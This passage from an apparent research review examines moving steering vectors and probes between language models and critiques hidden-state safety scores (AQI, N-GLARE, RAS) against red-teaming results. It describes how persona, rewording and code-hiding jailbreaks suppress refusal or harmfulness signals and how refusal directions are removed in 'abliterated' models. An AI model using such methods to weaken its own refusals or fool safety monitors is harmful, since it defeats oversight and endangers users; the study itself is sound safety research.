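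Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used a map fitted on ten million tokens to steer Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B. On most of the multiple-choice tests that Tan and colleagues had used, the larger model's answer scores under the converted vector correlated highly with its scores under its own vector. However, Bello and colleagues' formula adds the map's constant b to the converted vector, although b should cancel, and Chen and colleagues leave it out. Part of the vector that Bello and colleagues added to the model may therefore have been unrelated to the concept.

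Models may be easy to connect partly because their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, have similar geometry. Chen and colleagues point to 2025 work on this similarity by Lee, Weber and colleagues, who also used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes.

### Between families, probes carry over better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each of their three models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) to each of the other two. This gives six ordered pairs of models and, with two concepts, twelve cases. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, made up of Wikipedia sentences and the first halves of those sentences.

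In all twelve cases, the carried probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's margin over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe has 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40 of 0.47, or 85 percent.

A mean-difference direction carried over from another model had 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target model's own mean-difference direction, when both had the same side effect on neutral text. This percentage was lower than the corresponding percentage for probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

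The AUROC scale exaggerates this gap because good probes all score close to its maximum of 1. In the example, the two AUROCs correspond to separations of 2.66 and 1.81, so the carried probe keeps only 68 percent of the separation. In the experiment, it kept 65 to 79 percent, which was still more than the steering share in 9 of the 12 cases.

Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 80 percent strong and a share below 50 percent weak. By these rules, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between 50 and 80 percent. Two sentiment cases were strong for both steering and the probe, and one case was strong for the probe only. All twelve cases come from the same three models, so they are not independent, and the advantage of probes is a tendency rather than an established rule.

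Probes also transferred better than steering vectors for the direction that makes a model say it doesn't know. Transferred probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the above-chance AUROC, while transferred steering vectors produced 30 to 79 percent of the increase in "I don't know" replies to uncertain errors that the target model's own vector produced.

Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which predicted 48 to 70 percent of the variation in hidden states on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on Wikipedia sentences may miss part of what matters for judging an answer.

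### Which texts a map needs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how the choice of texts affects transfer. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered pairs. They moved a direction that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions by correctness, and tested it on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and on TruthfulQA. They also moved a sentiment probe.

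For correctness, the table shows the improvement from the carried direction as a share of the improvement from the target's own direction. A negative value means answers chosen using the carried direction were correct less often than those the model chose without it.

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
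| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar task texts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabeled texts from the task itself | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (target's own direction) | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

The same direction can therefore appear specific to one model or almost fully transferable, depending on the texts used to fit the map. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer, and the map fitted on ordinary questions had no examples in that format.

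The reason lies in how ridge regression works. Take an axis in model A's space along which the fitting texts have a total squared variation of s, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. If the two models' hidden states really are linearly related, the map carries a share

s / (s + λ)

of any direction along that axis. If s is nine times λ, 90 percent gets through, and if s is a quarter of λ, only 20 percent does. In the two-number example, suppose all the fitting texts have the same first number. The texts then contain no information about what a change in that number corresponds to in the other model, so the map turns the harm direction (3, 0) into (0, 0).

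Armstrong and colleagues combine these shares into a coverage score, the length of the part of the direction that gets through divided by the direction's full length. Computing it requires no labels from the target model. Across model pairs, maps and repeated runs, the score's rank correlation with successful transfer was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. But in their check on refusal, the score didn't predict which model pairs would work best with a given map.

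Coverage also explains why some earlier maps failed on new subjects. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on one of nine subject areas, the average R² was 0.48 on new texts from that area and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. A linear map between two models can therefore work well on the subjects it was fitted on but give useless predictions on others.

A direction carried over from another model saves the most work when labels are scarce. With ten unlabeled reviews to complete the map, the carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than a probe built in the target from ten labeled reviews. There is less reason to use a map when labels are plentiful, since a correctness direction built in the target from 200 labeled ARC questions did better than one carried over with 200 unlabeled questions.

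In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) also moved refusal interventions through fitted maps and changed how the target models responded. Armstrong and colleagues later did the same, but they did not steer with the correctness or sentiment directions, so it is unknown whether better coverage would close the gap that Sadeghi and Becker found for those kinds of concept.

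### One rotation for many words

Murphy and Brostow tested a more restricted map, a rotation, on the directions that most promote individual words. They used 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families.

For each pair, they fitted one rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They pushed the target model along the converted vector for a test word and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. A push toward "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these changes with those produced by the target's own vector for the same word.

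At late layers, the rotation gave a rank correlation of 0.72 between the two patterns, which is 92 percent of the 0.78 that the best linear map gave. In the middle layers, the correlations were 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the linear map, also a ratio of 92 percent. When the rotation was fitted on mismatched words, the correlation was zero or below.

Much of the agreement is already in the vectors that models use to score output words. A linear map fitted between those vectors alone reached 0.68.

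The 92 percent figure compares a rotation with the best map, so a rotation can score almost perfectly and still steer weakly if the best map loses most of a vector's effect. Murphy and Brostow's experiments with image models show how much a rotation's match to the best map can differ from its steering strength. They moved word vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and class vectors from the classifiers into language models. They also moved word vectors into SDXL, which generates images from text.

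| Transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Target's own vector | Rotation as a share of the best map | Rotation as a share of the own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 84% | 23% |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | 85% | 20% |
| Language model to SDXL | 55% | 66% | 89% | 83% | 62% |

The first two rows give the rise in the target word's or class's score relative to the others, on a scale where a rise of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. The last row gives the share of images that showed the new object. The rotation's effect as a share of the best map's effect was nearly the same in all three rows, but its share of the effect of the target model's own vector ranged from 20 to 62 percent. Only the second comparison shows how well a carried vector would replace one measured in the target model.

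### Where transfer failed or had no clear effect

Other experiments from 2026 are less favorable. In August, Agarwal tested steering across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports the main result as a win rate, which measures whether steering had an effect but not how large it was. Vectors carried over from another model had a win rate of 71.0 percent and the target model's own vectors 68.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was 65.7 percent, so even the target's own vectors added little, which made it hard to distinguish good transfer from poor transfer. The figures also use the best positive steering strength for each pair, which tends to inflate the results.

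According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering carried over for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and worked less well in smaller ones. They also describe an experiment by Syed, who moved a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The transferred direction changed the models' behavior, but random directions changed it about as much, so the change does not show that the transfer worked.

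Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used a small neural network to convert entire hidden states, instead of directions, from one model to another. The first test measured how often a converted state was closer to the target model's state for the same question than to its states for 19 other questions. In three pairs of models similar in design to today's chat models, this happened 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. In a fourth pair, where the target was the older FLAN-T5, the network did no better than chance.

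For each of the three successful pairs, Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted converted states into the target model while it generated text. Cárdenas Piepereit fed this text back into the target model to measure whether it resembled the original question more than any of the other 19 questions.

| Source and target | Correct state found | Text matched the question | Text matched after inserting a wrong state |
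|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The effect appeared in only one of the three pairs, although the maps had found the right state about equally often in all of them. Even in that pair, the generated text was usually only related to the question. For example, when given the state for a question about the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

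These results show that a map can match hidden states without giving control over the output. They are weaker evidence against moving directions, because each pair had only 30 trials and replacing a complete hidden state at one position differs from adding a concept vector at many. Armstrong and colleagues also successfully moved correctness and sentiment directions into a Mistral-7B model, though they used them to read hidden states, not to change the text.

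### In what sense directions are model-specific

Lin and colleagues describe concept directions as "typically model-specific." This is correct for a direction's numerical values, which can't simply be copied into an unrelated model. Models descended from the same base model are a partial exception, since Tsatsos's probes worked in them without any map.

A direction can be used outside the model where someone measured it. With a suitable map between models, a probe from one model family can work nearly as well in a model from another family as that model's own probe. The evidence for steering is more mixed, and the results depend on the concept, the models and the map.

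To move a direction between unrelated models, a researcher needs access to the hidden states of both. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface don't usually give outsiders this access. The researcher also needs to run the same texts through both models, and these texts have to resemble the ones the direction will be used on. Finally, the researcher has to set the threshold and steering strength again, using some labeled prompts or measurements of the target model's behavior.

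Researchers usually report transfer success relative to the target model's own direction. A probe moved from another model can therefore score 100 percent whether harmful prompts are easy or hard to detect in the target, so a successful transfer doesn't show which model is safer.

For example, the TruthfulQA and sentiment directions moved among all 11 of Armstrong and colleagues' models with almost no loss on average when the map included task texts. Yet without steering, Mistral-7B refused 9 percent of harmful prompts and Gemma-2-9B refused 95 percent. The researchers found that difference by giving both models the prompts and checking their answers.

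## Safety scores for whole models computed from hidden states

Three research groups have tried to predict differences like the one between Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B mainly from hidden states. Each group runs a set of texts through a model and turns the hidden states into one number. This approach is appealing because it takes less work than red-teaming, since recording hidden states requires only one pass over each text. To serve as a score for a whole model, each number still needs stated prompts, a shared unit and a tested relation to behavior.

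### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) in *Beyond Refusals*. It is based on the idea that a well-aligned model separates safe and unsafe texts in its hidden states, where each text is a prompt with an answer. The researchers combine each text's hidden states from different layers into one vector, using layer weights trained to separate safe and unsafe examples. Some of the separation they then measure may therefore come from training the weights.

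Two standard measures from cluster analysis describe how well the groups separate. The Xie–Beni index is

XBI = W / (nD²),

where n is the number of texts and D is the distance between the two group averages. W measures the spread within the groups, by adding up the squared distance of each text from its own group's average. XBI is small when the groups are compact and far apart. The Calinski–Harabasz index for two groups is

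CHI = (n − 2) B / W,

where B adds up, over all texts, the squared distance from the text's group average to the overall average. AQI combines the two measures:

AQI = λ / XBI + (1 − λ) CHI, with λ normally set to ½.

In the two-number example, the group averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so D² is 9. W is 6 and B is 9. XBI is 6 / (4 × 9), or one sixth, and CHI is 3, so AQI is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. If every text appears twice, the groups are no better separated, but CHI rises to 9 and AQI to 7.5. By this formula, scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of texts.

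Borah and colleagues combine the measures because they expect XBI to detect local overlap and CHI to detect overall separation. With two groups of equal size, however, B equals nD²/4, and so

CHI = (n − 2) / 4 × 1 / XBI.

The two measures then always rank models in the same order, and changing λ can't change the ranking. An appendix instead defines AQI as a product of powers of CHI and e^(−XBI), but for equal groups this formula also produces the same ranking. The published figures don't fit the equation above. For a batch of 128 texts, the paper reports an XBI of 0.097 and a CHI of 18.2, but the equation gives a CHI of about 325 for that XBI.

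The prompt population consists of 5,000 safe prompts from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 5,000 unsafe prompts from three collections of harmful or hateful text. A typical safe prompt is a question about the official language of Suriname, while an unsafe one is a question about how to sabotage a car. These prompts differ in subject and style as well as in safety, so a model with no safety training could probably separate them too. Fomin's probes had the same problem when they could identify the source dataset.

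Rotating or rescaling all the hidden states doesn't change either index, which removes one obstacle to comparing scores across models. Even so, Borah and colleagues warn that a score of 0.70 in Llama-2-7B may not mean the same as 0.70 in GPT-NeoX, which has a different architecture. They recommend comparing scores within a model family or calibrating them first.

To test how AQI relates to behavior, they compared it with scores from two language-model judges, including G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to grade answers. All the models tested were versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

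| Training and test | AQI | G-Eval | Other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained with human feedback on helpfulness and harm | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ordinary conversations, without safety examples | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model from the first row, tested with red-teaming prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI and both judges rank the rows in the same order, but the first and last rows use the same weights, so the table compares only three models. Two unrelated scores would rank three models identically one time in six. The drop from 0.85 to 0.40 also shows that the result depends strongly on the prompts, although the paper calls AQI "prompt-invariant".

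A wider test in the appendix covers eight models with 1.1 to 65 billion parameters, whose safety had been damaged by training. Models with a higher AQI always had a lower attack success rate. But sorting the models from smallest to largest also ranks them from least to most safe, with almost the same order as AQI. The test therefore can't show that AQI adds information beyond model size.

Borah and colleagues also present AQI as an early warning. When they trained the model in the first row further on ordinary conversations, AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while the judges' scores fell by only 0.01. They interpret this as damage that isn't yet visible in the answers. The drop would be an early warning if the model's answers later became less safe, or if new jailbreaks worked better on it. Without such a follow-up, the drop may reflect changes that don't affect safety. No result can count against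 the index if agreement with the judges is taken as support for it and disagreement as a sign of hidden damage.

### N-GLARE

AQI measures where texts lie, while N-GLARE measures how hidden states move during a conversation. Lin and colleagues use four kinds of conversation:

- Benign conversations are ordinary exchanges with a chatbot.
- Jailbreak conversations try to draw out a harmful answer over several turns.
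- Plain harmful conversations repeat the harmful request without disguise.
- Ideal-refusal conversations contain the user's messages from a jailbreak, but a fixed refusal replaces the assistant's replies.

The tested model reads these conversations but writes nothing, so any earlier replies come from the recording. A model that would have refused at the first turn may therefore have to read on as if it had complied. The researchers save the hidden state of the last token before each reply. They average these states within the lower, middle and upper layers and do the next steps separately for each group.

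The average hidden state of the benign conversations and the few main axes along which their states vary define a benign subspace. The residual of any other hidden state is the part of its difference from the benign average that lies outside those axes. The turning angle is the angle between this residual and the step to the next hidden state. An angle below 90 degrees means the conversation is moving further from the benign subspace.

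In the two-number example, the harmless prompts (1, 1) and (1, 3) average (1, 2) and vary only in the second number. The state (3, 1) has the residual (2, 0). If the next state is (5, 3), the step is (2, 2) and the turning angle is 45 degrees, so the conversation is moving away from the harmless prompts. If the next state is (1, 3), the step is (−2, 2) and the angle is 135 degrees, so it is moving back toward them.

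The method compares angles, so the very large norms of Gemma's hidden states cause no problem. Lin and colleagues also define whitened coordinates, but their formula for the turning angle doesn't use them.

Conversations differ in length, so the researchers place each step on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how far the hidden state has traveled, and cut the scale into slices. Within each slice they compare the angles from two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

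JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P / M).

P and Q are the two distributions of angles, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 80 percent of the jailbreak angles and 20 percent of the benign angles are below 90 degrees. If we sort the angles into just two categories, below 90 degrees and the rest, M has 50 percent in each and the divergence is 0.28.

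Two ratios summarize the slices after averaging over the layer groups:

JB/PB = total JS(jailbreak, benign) / total JS(plain harmful, benign)

JR min/max = smallest JS(jailbreak, refusal) / largest JS(jailbreak, refusal).

A high JB/PB means that jailbreaks stand out from benign conversations about as clearly as undisguised harmful requests do. A high JR min/max means that the difference between the jailbreak and the ideal refusal lasts throughout the conversation. The final score, the JSS-Proxy, is the average of the two ratios.

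### Where equal weighting matters

Lin and colleagues compared the proxy with the average result of 21 red-teaming tests for more than 40 models. The tests had over 7,000 cases in total. They measured agreement between the two model rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no overall agreement and −1 for reversed rankings. They report strong agreement, with near-perfect matches in selected subsets and a mild decline as they added more models.

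Readers can use the paper's appendix to check how much each ratio contributes. The table shows the seven Qwen2.5 models. The last column is an overall safety score, where higher is safer.

| Model size | JB/PB | JR min/max | Proxy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.178 | 0.572 | 0.375 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.673 | 0.489 | 52.4 |
| 3B | 0.369 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 51.2 |
| 7B | 0.441 | 0.535 | 0.488 | 55.2 |
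| 14B | 0.404 | 0.459 | 0.432 | 68.6 |
| 32B | 0.523 | 0.475 | 0.499 | 68.8 |
| 72B | 0.627 | 0.553 | 0.590 | 79.4 |

The proxy, which averages JB/PB and JR min/max, has a Kendall's tau of 0.62 with the safety score. JB/PB alone has a tau of 0.81 and JR min/max alone has −0.05, so in this family averaging the ratios gives a worse ranking than using JB/PB alone. Sorting the models by size gives a better ranking than both, with a tau of 0.90. Seven models are too few to choose new weights, but they are enough to show that equal weighting affects the ranking.

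The ratios also have different ranges, since JR min/max can't exceed 1 but JB/PB reaches 1.42 in the appendix. Among the 35 models with both ratios in the appendix, the four with JB/PB above 1 have the four highest proxies, but three of them have below-median safety scores. A JB/PB above 1 means that jailbreaks stand out from benign conversations more than plain harmful requests do, and it isn't clear why that should make a model safer.

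The ranking also depends partly on the choice of conversations, although the method specifies which ones to use. Lin and colleagues ranked ten models using four collections of jailbreaks and four of benign conversations. Rankings from different jailbreak collections had an average tau of 0.54, and those from different benign collections 0.52. A tau of 0.54 means that 23 percent of pairs change order, or about 10 of the 45 pairs in this test.

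### Signals during training, and the saving in cost

N-GLARE has stronger evidence from training runs, where the researchers could watch hidden states and answers change together. They trained versions of one base model with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. Some runs favored safe answers and others harmful ones. The runs also varied in which parts of the model they changed and how much freedom the training had.

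In about 76 percent of the runs that favored harmful answers, the internal signal changed before behavior did. In the runs that favored safe answers, the separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74 percent of cases, with a median lead of 4.4 training steps. The separation between jailbreaks and benign conversations changed before the refusal rate in 64 percent of cases, with a median lead of 1.4 steps.

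The lead was much less clear for the unsafe rate, the share of answers that a separate safety classifier labeled unsafe. The separation between jailbreaks and refusals led the unsafe rate in 45 percent of cases and lagged it in 48 percent. The refusal rate counts phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the internal signal gives better warning of a change in refusal wording than of harmful answers. All the runs started from the same model, so these results support using the signal to monitor one model's training but not to compare unrelated models.

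Lin and colleagues report that N-GLARE uses less than 1 percent of the tokens and running time that red-teaming does. The token figure depends on counting one pass over an example as one token, however long the example is, while counting every token that the attacker, the tested model and the judge generate in red-teaming. N-GLARE also takes its attacks from existing recordings, so the work of creating them was already done. The reduction in running time is more informative, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

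### RAS

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the narrower goal of comparing an official chat model with models that developers made by modifying it or training from the same base. A direction found in one model often still works in related models, as Tsatsos's probes did, so a transfer map isn't needed.

The method computes a mean difference at each layer of the official model, called the reference, from 11 harmful and 11 safe prompts. For each new model, it measures the cosine between that direction and the model's hidden states on 11 harmful prompts and 11 jailbreak versions of them. It averages over a range of layers that the researchers choose by inspection, then gives the two kinds of prompt equal weight. The result is the alignment score s. The drop from the reference is

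d = s(reference) − s(model).

A drop of a given size can mean different things in different families, so Huang and colleagues calibrate the scale on other models from each family whose attack success rates they have already measured. They divide d by b, the median drop among calibration models that comply with at least 80 percent of harmful requests. They then multiply by γ, which is larger in families where a given drop goes with a larger rise in compliance. The Refusal Alignment Score is

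RAS = 100 / (1 + e^(5(x − 0.75))), with x = γd / b.

In one example, the researchers weakened the refusal direction of a Llama-3.1-8B model in eight steps. The resulting model's alignment score is −0.116, which is 0.354 below the reference score of 0.238. Dividing this drop by b (0.378) and multiplying by γ (0.971) gives 0.910, and the final score is 31. The table also includes two models from the calibration set, scored with the same formula.

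| Llama-3.1-8B version | Alignment score | Harmful requests answered | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model (reference) | 0.238 | 10.6% | 97.7 |
| Fireplace2 | 0.049 | 35.8% | 79 |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.004 | 93.9% | 68 |
| Refusal weakened in eight steps | −0.116 | 81.5% | 31 |

Lexi-Uncensored-V2 answers more harmful requests than the last model but scores more than twice as high. Its training apparently removed refusals without moving the hidden states far from the reference's direction. The formula also scores one Gemma variant lower than the Gemma reference (86 versus 97.7), even though the variant complies with fewer harmful requests (7.6 percent versus 23.0 percent).

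Every reference model scores 97.7, because its drop is measured from itself and is therefore zero. But the Llama reference answered 10.6 percent of the harmful requests, the Gemma reference 23.0 percent and the Qwen reference 23.6 percent. So although all three families are scored from 0 to 100, the same score can correspond to different behavior in different families. Huang and colleagues make the same point and warn against reading RAS as the probability that a model is safe.

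### How well RAS predicts behavior

Huang and colleagues tested RAS on 18 models that they hadn't used for calibration, six from each family. They gave the models harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark separate from the prompts used to compute the score, and a language model judged the answers. RAS had a rank correlation of 0.851 with the share of requests that did not succeed, and the two measures ranked 127 of the 153 model pairs (83 percent) in the same order.

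These models made the test fairly easy. Eight of them have "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic" in their names, meaning someone deliberately weakened their refusals, in some cases by removing the refusal direction itself. Suppose all eight comply more often than the other ten. A score that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the models within each group at random would agree on about 76 percent of pairs. RAS does better than that, but much of its agreement may come from recognizing models with weakened refusals. Recognizing such models is still useful for checking whether a downloaded model has lost its safeguards.

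The benchmark contains only direct requests, so the test doesn't show how well RAS predicts resistance to jailbreaks, even though half of the alignment score comes from jailbreak prompts.

The direction is fairly stable. Huang and colleagues computed it from five separate sets of prompts in the Llama reference and found an average cosine of 0.939 between the resulting directions, with a minimum of 0.888. The reference's average alignment was 0.298 on the prompts used to compute the direction and 0.287 on the other sets. They ran this test only on the reference, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of other models would stay the same with new prompts.

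The researchers also varied four settings in the calibration. Moving the center of the curve from 0.75 to other values between 0.40 and 1.10 changed scores by up to 20 points on average, but didn't change the ranking. Across all the settings they tried, agreement on pairs stayed between 81.7 and 83.7 percent. The ranking is much more stable than the scores, so the results of a rule such as "reject any model below 70" would depend heavily on where the researchers placed the center. They didn't vary the equal weighting of harmful and jailbreak prompts in this test.

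RAS took 907 seconds to score five Llama models, including setup, compared with 2,862 seconds for the direct test. This comparison assumes that the attack success rates of the reference model and the seven calibration models are already known. If measuring each of those eight also takes 572 seconds, as it did for a new Llama model, RAS saves time only when scoring at least eleven new models. A laboratory checking many versions of one model could easily reach that number, but someone choosing between two models would not.

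### Rankings within and across families

RAS does somewhat better at comparing versions of one model than at comparing models from different families. It agreed with the direct test on 40 of 45 pairs within a family (89 percent) and on 87 of 108 pairs from different families (81 percent). But each family has only six models, and for Gemma the 95 percent confidence interval for the rank correlation runs from 0 to 1.

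For N-GLARE, the difference looks much larger in the paper's appendix. Across the 35 models, Kendall's tau between the proxy and the overall safety score is about 0.1, within the range expected by chance. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest proxy, 0.16, but the third-highest safety score, 80.0. Lin and colleagues compare the proxy with an average over the red-teaming tests, which may differ from the appendix's overall score, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the appendix gives little support to the claim that the proxy puts all models on one scale.

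Selecting which models to compare can also make the scores appear to agree with red-teaming more than they do. If researchers examine many small groups of models, the two rankings will match closely in some groups by chance. In a fair test, researchers would fix the formula, conversations and models before seeing the red-teaming results.

None of the three papers independently checks the others. *N-GLARE* does not cite AQI, and *RAS* cites neither. A direct comparison would require running all three methods on the same models, preferably models of similar size from several families, so that size alone couldn't produce the ranking.

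### What agreement with red-teaming can establish

Agreement with a red-teaming ranking is only as informative as the red-teaming itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support the claim that one system is safer than another. Each rate estimates how often attacks from a particular population succeed under a particular definition of success. If two tests use different populations or definitions, the difference between their rates may come from the tests rather than the systems.

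In Lin and colleagues' appendix, Qwen2.5-7B's safety scores range from 8 on one red-teaming test to nearly 100 on another. Its average score and its place in the ranking that the proxy is supposed to match therefore depend on how many tests of each kind the researchers include.

The gap can be just as wide for models that act through software. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published attack success rates for models that operate a browser or computer. One attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against GPT-4o 98 percent of the time, while the paper's own hand-written attacks reached at most about 7 percent. The paper also cites evidence that safety in text doesn't fully carry over to tool use. The validation of N-GLARE and RAS covers only text answers, so close agreement there doesn't show whether a model would, for example, delete files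 on an attacker's instruction.

A hidden-state score could in principle detect a weakness that red-teaming had missed. To test this, researchers would have to compute the scores first, then develop new attacks and check whether the scores predict which models fail. Comparing the scores with existing tests isn't enough, because a score that ranks models exactly as those tests do would miss the same weaknesses, and one that ranks them differently may be wrong. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a drop in AQI is an early warning.

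The score should also be compared with a small direct test. If a judge reads answers to 200 randomly chosen harmful requests, the estimated compliance rate has a 95 percent margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues' direct test of a new Llama model took less than ten minutes. A faster indirect score is worth having when there are hundreds of versions to check, but only if it loses less accuracy than using fewer prompts would.

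Borah and colleagues propose adding AQI to the training objective so that further training keeps the hidden states of safe and unsafe texts apart. This might help preserve refusals, but it would make AQI weaker evidence of safety, because training could increase the separation without changing the model's answers.

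## Models that recognize danger and still answer

A model's hidden states can differ reliably between dangerous and harmless requests even when the model answers both. Researchers often say that such a model recognizes danger, which means only that its hidden states differ in this way. This matters for every safety score computed from hidden states, including N-GLARE and RAS.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

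Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using prompts in which harmfulness and refusal almost always occurred together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the other two combinations: harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it. They studied the template because chat models refused harmful instructions much less often without it.

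At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to those for refused harmful instructions than to those for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless instructions. Refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. The hidden state at the end of the instruction therefore mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the one at the end of the template mainly reflects whether the model is about to answer or refuse. This fits what Mishra and colleagues found in 15 models.

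Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusal counts whether the two directions do different things.

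To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so judging an instruction harmful calls for an agreeable word. The table gives their two examples.

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
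| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict in both cases. The refusal direction produced "No" even for the bomb, where "No" means the request is harmless. It seems to make words of refusal more likely regardless of what they mean in context. A reader of the online summary *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way. So the test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that either one represents a whole concept.

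When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal sign of harmfulness barely changed. They also used this sign as a detector in Qwen2, where it correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 in the same test.

### When the sign appears

Jailbreaks can suppress a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each signal in five model families and studied three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. These measurements come from layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are nearly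 perpendicular. They are much more alike around layer 12, so a researcher who looked only there could mistake them for one direction.

After the model began to answer, its hidden states under the first two jailbreaks resembled those for openly harmful answers. Under the third, the signs of harm were weaker, but the hidden states still differed from those for harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognize harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognize the request as harmful. This is less surprising than it sounds, because by then the harmful text is part of the model's input. They also plotted each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

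The refusal sign can also disappear late in a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports on reasoning models that do badly on safety benchmarks. Scores from a refusal probe stayed about as high as in safer models through most of the written reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the last tokens. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals.

### Counting words before the answer

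*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compares models by scoring an internal sign that they recognize danger. Its method, JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), counts the safety-related words that a model is ready to express just before it answers.

It relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that describes how a small change in a hidden state there affects the last layer's hidden states, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens. One multiplies a hidden state h by J and then applies the model's own final steps:

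word scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh)).

Here norm is the final normalization, and U is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later, though they may not appear in the answer. For example, when a model processed search results containing a prompt injection, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "injection".

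At the last token before the answer, JADR takes the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. It counts how many are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and adds up the counts from all layers. The score for the whole model, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC of these totals, which is the chance that a random dangerous prompt has a higher total than a random harmless one.

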